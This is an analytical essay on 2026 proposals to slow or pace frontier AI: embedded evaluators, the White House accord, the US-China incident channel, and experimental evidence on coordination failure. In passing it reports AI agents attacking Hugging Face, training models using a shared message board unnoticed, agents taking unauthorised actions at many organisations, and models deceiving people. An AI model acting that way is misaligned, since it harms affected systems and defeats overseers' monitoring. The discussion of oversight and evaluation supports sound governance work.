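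Finally, AI development is easier to hide than the work that earlier moratoria covered. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Biologists had to publish to get any credit, and He Jiankui wanted the world to know what he had done. An AI developer can benefit from a model it uses only internally, where rivals can't see it. In 1963, negotiators dealt with hidden nuclear testing by banning only the tests that could be detected from abroad. A similar AI agreement would limit large data centres and new chips but not better algorithms, much as the treaty did not ban underground tests.

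## How far did the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI get?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices, six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. But the leading developers had still not agreed to slow down together.

### June to August: asking for the option

Anthropic went first, with a June essay on AI that builds AI. The company argued that the world should have the option of slowing down, and said it expected to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI responded that governments should make that decision. The two positions are compatible, because a government could bring about the joint slowdown Anthropic described, but both let a company carry on until somebody else acts.

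Amodei made his own case for government action that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Anthropic's policy proposals would give governments the authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that presents significant risks, according to Outlook India. That authority might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

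The three-paragraph staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July. Its signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to set a common pace. They ask for American help in developing those tools, but don't say what the tools are or who would decide to use them.

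thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted a day after it appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The twenty names at the top of the list include OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. None of the twenty works for xAI or a Chinese developer, so the list is better evidence of opinion at the other American laboratories than of opinion across the whole frontier.

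The signatories' personal comments show how much they disagreed about what should come next. John Schulman, chief scientist of the American AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Edward Hughes, a scientist at Inherent, mainly wanted time to understand how AI would change society. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought American support was essential to "the liberties of the free world", which is a less promising basis for a deal with China than Gao's concern for everyone's survival.

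Schulman said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Players in an assurance game find it easier to hold back when they have common knowledge, so the statement may have done some good without asking anyone to stop. However, most of the people who signed it don't decide whether their company trains a model.

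The statement also left open what pacing would mean in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, defines it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, may build AI above a specified capability level. A regulator could enforce that if it could measure capability. Amodei's definition, under which companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe, requires someone to judge how much time is adequate.

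Over the summer the argument shifted towards when to start slowing down. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, people grew far more alarmed as they learned more about the July attack on Hugging Face. For months, the models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had once written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, so the essay was a considerable change of position. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and voiced fears that AI could threaten human existence, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

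Amodei gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, might take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at those figures. Later disclosures support his claim that the problem went beyond one attack. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

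He also explains why he supports slowing down now but thought it made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

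His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
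3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic unilaterally committed itself to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, but it made no unilateral commitment to slow down. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any later promise to do so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" what a company is doing. He also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators worked on a law.

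The plan is weakest on China. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which he estimates could use up the whole American lead. He therefore supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. These measures might preserve the lead, but they also give China's government a reason to see pacing as a way of holding China back, and global coordination needs that government's consent.

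### Who endorsed the essay, and what they promised

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI had been considering the subject for several weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. He did not promise that OpenAI would train models more slowly, even if Anthropic did.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he thought companies were more likely to hold back releases than research. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also backed the call for pacing. Agreement among the heads of four leading laboratories was much more than the organisers of the 2023 letter had achieved, but the only new promise was Altman's on evaluators.

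Both Anthropic and xAI were also seeking money from investors. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share sale, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. A company about to list its shares may benefit from looking responsible, which is a fair reason to discount praise for an essay. It is a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity, because investors who are paying for rapid growth may not want to hear that the company should slow down.

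### Who didn't want to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He was more enthusiastic about the White House accord later that month, calling it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in what each laboratory was building, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The two views are consistent for someone who believes that good controls make AI safe enough at its present speed.

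President Trump did not want a slowdown either. CNBC reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and did not want to impede an industry driving the economy and the stock market. He has also argued that beating China is the priority. The 2026 appeals mostly relied on Washington to bring rivals together, so his opposition was a bigger obstacle than Zuckerberg's.

Others suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from newcomers. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had this worry about their request for an antitrust exemption. Safety requirements can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a small laboratory couldn't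 match that. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, which limits the harm to small ones. But a limit on the rate of progress would make it harder for a challenger to overtake the leaders, unless it applied only to whichever company was ahead.

Fear of China is harder to answer because many supporters of pacing share it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, Chinese leaders might treat an American slowdown as a chance to do so, and might be less willing to agree to a pause while they still hope to win the race.

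### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
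- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord extended a weaker version of Amodei's first step to Google, Meta and xAI. It is weaker because an auditor might visit only occasionally, whereas an embedded evaluator works inside the company all the time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement specifies no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore comply using very different tests, and neither could rely on the other's results.

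None of the four layers requires a company to slow down, or to stop training while it fixes a problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' meetings might still help with pacing, because they bring together most of the necessary American developers with the president's approval. However, that approval does not protect them from antitrust law if they start to discuss a slowdown.

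Outside audits are also less informative than they may seem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, according to the companies and evaluators, the science is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model would behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks that tests are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. The Hugging Face attack involved such a group. Evaluators can more easily tell whether a company is running a particular training job than whether the resulting model is safe, so they may be better at checking that companies are keeping to a slowdown than at certifying that it can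 end.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue on AI at their summit in Washington, a few days before the accord. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also planned a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China gave a similar account but avoided Trump's term, saying only that it respected the American wording.

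InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

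Triolo also thought each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it never receives. The White House accord doesn't require this, so a company could comply with all four layers by reporting a problem to its own board.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power station, an early call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel wouldn't reveal a secret training run, and neither government has to limit training, declare its chips or admit inspectors. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations between the two countries would allow.

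It is less clear whether the November exchange took place. Russia's state news agency, Sputnik, reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control. The remarks Sputnik reports describe plans and do not mention a completed round of talks. Comparing test methods would be a small step towards the tools that the July signatories wanted, because two countries can't agree to stop at a given capability unless they measure it the same way.

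### Did the evaluators get in?

The first evaluators had entered OpenAI before Altman made his promise. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and could not take their OpenAI laptops out of the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals.

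This went reasonably well as a trial. The evaluators found real weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. But a rival couldn't safely decide to pause based on a public summary if it couldn't tell what OpenAI had removed.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic would pay for it, and the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the laboratory. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own position, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), that evaluators need financial and operational independence.

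The arrangement Anthropic announced with METR on 15 October is much stronger. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more flexible during the talks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

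Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the top level, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was at the lowest.

Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. A model's architecture, or basic design, would matter during a pause because counting chips can't reveal algorithmic progress such as a better design. Anthropic's reason for withholding it is understandable, since an evaluator who later joined a competitor could take the design with them.

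OpenAI was slower to formalise its promise. In October, CNBC reported that the company was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. The dispute shows why METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, since an evaluator learns much less from employees who think an honest answer could get them fired, whether or not they are right.

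On 2 December, thezvi wrote that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies had intellectual property to hide. That seems fair. Anthropic installed a serious team within about five weeks of promising one, but with exceptions that Amodei's essay hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had run a useful pilot, but a month after Altman's promise it still hadn't settled the terms for the pilot's permanent successor.

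### OpenAI restarts, and Amodei asks for a law

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. It had not promised a minimum length, so resuming broke no commitment.

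OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The delay did little harm, since no other company had stopped in return. But if Anthropic had been holding back on the understanding that OpenAI was doing the same, it could have continued to do so for three weeks after OpenAI restarted, unless OpenAI told it privately. To the public, the pause seemed to last three times as long as it did. Giving an evaluator the right to announce a restart would solve this problem fairly easily.

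In November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

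thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the reports and audits would have much force. He thinks that a company which wanted to evade a reporting requirement could write something that satisfied the law and revealed little. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for California's AI law and keeping a different one "for real". An embedded evaluator could compare the two, so the elements of Amodei's law would work better together than separately. The September accord had meanwhile left legislation as something that the country might consider later.

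### Which promises would help a rival to hold back?

A developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know what its rivals have promised, whether it can check, and whether they will respond to its own restraint. The commitments of 2026 look like this:

| Commitment | Is it specific? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: would expect to slow or pause if the other leaders verifiably did | No; it gives no length or scope | Not until the others have stopped | Yes |
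| Anthropic, September: embedded evaluators | Yes, since October | Mostly; METR can publish and criticise redactions | No |
| OpenAI, September: embedded evaluators | Not by mid-October | Only partly in the summer pilot | No |
| Six companies, September: White House accord | Partly; four layers, but no common tests | Only through auditors that each company arranges | No |
| US and China, September: dialogue and incident channel | No; they have not defined an incident | Outsiders can see whether they meet, but little else | Both have to take part |
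| Anthropic, November: try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research | Yes | By evaluators inside the company, in principle | No |

The staff statement and Musk's endorsement are missing from the table because neither contains a promise.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only commitment in the table that both names a length of time and could slow research directly. The wait is short, and because Anthropic will observe it whatever its rivals do, it gives them no extra reason to wait. Anthropic's June position is the only one that rewards a rival company for slowing down, but the rival couldn't tell what it would get in return.

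Conditional offers are the useful kind in an assurance game, but companies avoid making them to competitors, partly because of antitrust law. Anthropic might offer, for example, to delay its next large training run by three months if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same and METR confirmed the delay at all three companies. OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability thresholds came closer to such an offer than anything in the table, but it didn't specify a first threshold or who would check it.

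## Do failed attempts and public mistakes make later ones harder?

The best-known call for a pause failed in 2023, yet the 2026 calls to slow down won much more support from company heads. A failed attempt therefore doesn't rule out later ones, but it could still make them harder. The 2026 calls might have got further if nobody had asked for a pause in 2023.

There are at least four ways this could happen:

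- People warn of a danger, nothing terrible happens, and the next warning sounds like another false alarm.
- Supporters use up influence on an early pause and have less of it when a pause would do more good.
- A blunder or an unpopular supporter makes the idea itself look foolish or dangerous.
- Someone breaks a promise to hold back, and others expect the same next time.

A single failure need not have all of these effects. For example, no developer promised to pause after the 2023 letter, so nobody can have learned from its failure that developers break such promises.

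### False alarms

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the people who raised the alarm could lose credibility, and it could become harder for anyone to win support for AI safety work. He lists many other ways a push for a pause could backfire and calls them "quite plausible", but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

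In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending. The 2023 letter's signatories asked for a precaution and didn't predict a disaster by any particular date, but critics have treated the letter as a warning of immediate danger.

A few years without a disaster should count heavily against warnings that put the yearly risk very high, but hardly at all against those that put it low. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5% a year, a critic puts it at 0.1%, and an observer gives each a 50% chance of being right. After three years without a disaster, the campaigner's chance of being right falls only to 46%. If the campaigner had claimed 50% a year, it would fall to 11%.

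The public may not reason like this, and studies of weather warnings give some idea of what people do instead. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with larger and smaller shares of false warnings in the past. Other things being equal, a rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The natural explanation is that people ignored more warnings where more had been false, though the study didn't observe whether anyone ignored one.

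Other studies have found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents took shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, found that an earlier false alarm played little part in whether people on the Carolina coast evacuated before a hurricane in 1996. Evacuating disrupts a household more than sheltering does, which makes it more like a pause.

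AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that make a false-alarm effect less likely in some respects and more likely in others. Tornado warnings come from one official source, and residents may hear dozens of them and learn within hours whether each was right. There have been only a few prominent calls to pause AI, from different people, and nobody can say for certain whether a model that caused no disaster came close to causing one. People therefore have less reason to conclude that the AI warnings were false. But people who live with tornadoes also know that some warnings are true, whereas most of the public had no comparable experience with AI until the summer of 2026.

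A warning can also look false after people heed it. Programmers spent years correcting date errors in computer systems before 2000, and when very little broke, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. A successful pause in AI development could lead people to the same conclusion about the risks it was meant to prevent.

Campaigners can at least avoid raising the alarm too early. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with 10²³ or more calculations, which it thought could threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Meta's openly available Llama 2 had already passed that level. The Future Society hadn't predicted that such models would cause a catastrophe, but critics can easily call the threshold a false alarm because no catastrophe has followed.

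### Should supporters save a pause for later?

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of very advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he hadn't signed the 2023 letter because an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a later one. He expects AI progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. He thinks that having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter a great deal at that point, and that clear evidence of what AI could do would make governments more willing to act.

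Shulman has two reasons to think so. The first is that companies and countries that pause lose ground to those that don't, which would leave careful developers with a smaller lead to use for safety work when it matters most. The second is that a pause annoys its opponents a lot for the amount of safety it adds, so he would put it far down the list of things to ask politicians for, below intense work on alignment and giving governments the ability to supervise developers.

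Bostrom likewise fears that people who live through an early pause will decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. He thinks a month of delay adds the most safety once a very capable system exists and researchers can test it directly. But in this paper he considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that advanced AI might prevent. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer and earlier delay.

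Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an indefinite global pause with the group PauseAI, thinks the public needs to hear about pausing early. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she says that people in the AI safety community advised against publishing the 2023 letter, and that listening to them would have been a huge mistake because the public was ready for it. She doubts that anyone can time a campaign precisely. She thinks a movement gains influence as more people hear its case, and that a serious accident will lead to a pause only if people already see pausing as a remedy.

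Other supporters of an early pause point to evidence that American presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to get later ones through. If influence works like that, an early pause would make a later one more likely. But this evidence is about successes, so it gives little reassurance about campaigns that fail, as most campaigns for a pause have so far.

This disagreement is important because, for a campaign that will probably fail, the effect on later attempts can easily matter more than the pause it is asking for. Suppose a late pause would do ten times as much good as an early one. If an early pause cut the chance of a late one from 40% to 30%, the loss would cancel the benefit. If a campaign has only a 5% chance of winning the early pause, its average gain is 5% of that pause's value, and a change of half a percentage point in the chance of a late pause would matter as much.

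Elmore says Shulman later told her he had meant to criticise unilateral pauses. That fits what he told 80,000 Hours about developers falling behind. He also said there that he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. His point about the political downsides still applies to anyone who asks politicians for a pause.

Shulman mostly worries about starting a pause too early, though, while Elmore mostly defends asking for one early. A campaigner can accept both arguments by asking now for a pause that would begin when a model fails a test, or for the means to enforce a pause. The employees who signed the July 2026 staff statement did roughly that.

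### Mistakes and unpopular supporters

People often judge an idea by who supports it and how those supporters behave. The false signatures on the 2023 letter made some people in AI distrust the real ones, and Musk's support led others to suspect a plot against OpenAI. Neither had anything to do with whether a pause was a good idea, but a hostile politician could still use them to avoid discussing the idea itself.

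Experiments on protest suggest that bad behaviour loses support, at least for the people responsible. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests by various movements. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly.

The effect on other groups in the same movement can be the opposite. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a faction that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. An embarrassing protest might therefore hurt the group that held it while helping a more cautious one. Both papers measured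 what people thought straight after reading a description, so they are weak evidence about whether a government would reject a treaty years later.

At least one alarming incident has been linked to AI protest. In November 2025, according to WIRED, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a small protest group. Stop AI said that one of its members had assaulted another and renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police. These are allegations about one person, and Stop AI is separate from PauseAI, despite the similar names.

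Bostrom lists violence by radicalised supporters among the dangers of campaigning for a pause, along with polarisation that could make careful policy impossible. The November incident shows why he worries about violence, but it doesn't show that support for slowing AI fell as a result. Eight months later, OpenAI employees were among those who signed the staff statement. The signatories asked for something much milder than Stop AI wanted, so the incident may still have hurt Stop AI.

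### What a broken promise teaches

When someone breaks an agreement, the others have good reason to trust the next agreement less. In the assurance game between two developers, each needed to be at least 50% confident that the other would pause. A single broken promise can lower that confidence below 50%.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be reliable, keeping 95% of its promises, or unreliable, keeping 40%. Before seeing how the rival behaves, the developer should put the chance that it will keep a promise to pause at 67.5%, which is enough for both to hold back. If the rival then breaks a promise, the chance that it is reliable falls to about 8%, and the chance that it will keep its next promise falls to 44%. The developer should now race, even though it would still prefer a joint pause.

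Inspections can restore some of the lost confidence without making anyone more honest. If the prospect of getting caught led an unreliable rival to keep 60% of its promises, the developer's confidence would rise back to 63%. Kennedy drew a similar lesson when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

How a promise ends also matters. Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge to pause alone and did not claim that the old policy was still in force. That is very different from secretly training a model during a pause. But a rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next pledge should remember that the company dropped an earlier one just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. A law, or a contract with a penalty, would give the rival more to rely on.

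### How groups get stuck

Economists have studied groups that fail to cooperate even though nobody would gain by cheating. For their experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put people in groups of 14 to 16 and had each choose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each person's pay depended on their own number and on the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen. These are some of the payoffs:

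| Own choice | Lowest choice is 7 | Lowest choice is 4 | Lowest choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone does best if they all choose 7, and nobody can gain by choosing a lower number when the others choose 7. But a person who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1. This is an assurance game with more players and more options.

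All seven groups failed. From the fourth round onwards, somebody in every group chose 1. By contrast, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached 7. Group size explains much of this difference. If the only alternative to everyone else choosing 7 is that somebody chooses 1, a person choosing between 1 and 7 needs to be at least 50% confident that everyone else will choose 7. In a group of 15 where the others decide independently, that requires each of them to be about 95% likely to choose 7.

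Later experiments with similar games found the same pattern. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, published in 2006, collected the results for the fifth round:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

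Weber adds that the groups that fell to the lowest choice couldn't raise it again. This is the best laboratory evidence that failure can perpetuate itself. The players keep choosing low numbers because they have seen the group fail and expect it to fail again, not because they are greedy or dishonest. If they were right, choosing a high number would cost them money.

If these results carried over directly, a pause between two leading developers would look much easier than one among six. But the players couldn't talk, whereas company heads can negotiate, hire auditors and sign contracts, so the experiments probably overstate how hard it is to agree. They probably also understate how tempting it is to cheat, because the players had no reason to undercut a cooperating group and a developer might.

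### How groups recover

Groups can sometimes avoid the trap by starting small. Weber had pairs of students play until they were cooperating, then gradually added others, up to twelve players. In nine groups, newcomers could see all of the group's past results, and everyone knew this, while in three groups newcomers saw none. Another five groups started with twelve players.

Every group that started with twelve people fell to the lowest choice, 1, at some point, and so did every group whose newcomers knew nothing of its history. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, six still had a minimum above 1 when they first reached twelve people, including three still at 7, and the other three had already fallen to 1. So starting small helped only when newcomers could see that the group had cooperated, and not always then.

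For AI, this suggests beginning with two developers that trust each other, letting an auditor publish what they do, and adding others later. Anthropic and OpenAI would be the obvious pair. But the students waiting to join Weber's groups couldn't affect the ones already playing and received a fixed payment while they waited, whereas a developer outside a pause could use the time to catch up. The method would work better for sharing test results or letting in evaluators, because a company can do either without losing its lead.

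Weber also describes a separate experiment in which a participant acted as manager and decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers expanded too quickly, and cooperation declined. Two of them started over, grew their groups more slowly and got twelve people to cooperate at levels of 6 and 7. Two groups are a small sample, but they show that success can follow a visible failure if someone changes the method.

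Raising the rewards can also help. Brandts and Cooper (2006) had groups of four play employees whose pay depended on the lowest effort anyone in the group made. Everyone earned 200 points if nobody made an effort and 240 if all made the maximum effort, but a person who made the maximum effort alone earned nothing. An employee therefore needed to be 83% confident that the others would make the maximum effort to prefer it to making none, and most groups settled into low effort. When the experimenters raised the bonus for joint effort, groups cooperated more.

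Large increases worked no better than small ones, even though a larger bonus makes high effort much safer. The largest would have given everyone 560 points for maximum effort and cut the required confidence to 36%. People may have taken any change as a signal to try again. Once a group was cooperating, it mostly carried on even after the bonus fell. Regulators might therefore not need to offer developers a permanent reward for restraint, although an AI company would face a much stronger temptation to stop cooperating than these employees did.

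In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005), a manager could raise the bonus or send messages to a group that had been failing, and the messages worked better. The best ones plainly asked for high effort and pointed out that everyone would gain. A company head who wants a joint pause might do better to make a specific offer than to describe how bad the race is.

All these games resemble an assurance game, in which cooperation is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. *Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) tested a prisoner's dilemma in which each person could keep tokens or put them in a common pot. According to Andreoni and Croson, groups of five played ten rounds, and each token in the pot paid half its value to every member. The group therefore received two and a half tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor got back only half a token.

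Contributions fell over the ten rounds, but jumped back up when Andreoni unexpectedly announced that participants would play again. They rose especially in groups that had stayed together, even though these people had just watched each other stop giving. This suggests that people hadn't simply learned never to contribute. Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), also found that simple learning couldn't explain the results, but its results, unlike Andreoni's, were compatible with people contributing strategically.

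Past disappointment evidently doesn't stop people from trying again after a fresh start. But in other experiments of this kind, contributions rose after a restart and then fell again because the incentives hadn't changed. A new summit or a new name for a pause might bring developers back to negotiations, but they would keep to a pause only if someone changed what they gain by racing.

### Later calls compared with the 2023 letter

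If the 2023 letter had badly damaged the cause, later calls should have struggled to find supporters. They didn't, though they asked for very different things:

| Call | What it asked for | Who backed it | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | About 30,000 people, including Bengio and Musk, but not Altman, Amodei or Hassabis | Imposed no moratorium |
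| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | The European Commission's president quoted it in a major speech |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | Adopted no ban |
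| Staff statement, July 2026 | American help to develop tools for pacing AI research | More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei | Trump opposed a slowdown |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators and coordinated pacing | Altman, Musk and Hassabis | A voluntary accord followed, with no slowdown |

The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Executives signed it only two months after the letter, so the letter hadn't made them too embarrassed to talk about extinction. But signing the statement committed them to nothing. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he would support the statement but not the letter. He thought fewer people had been willing to sign the letter largely because of the question of what would happen during a pause.

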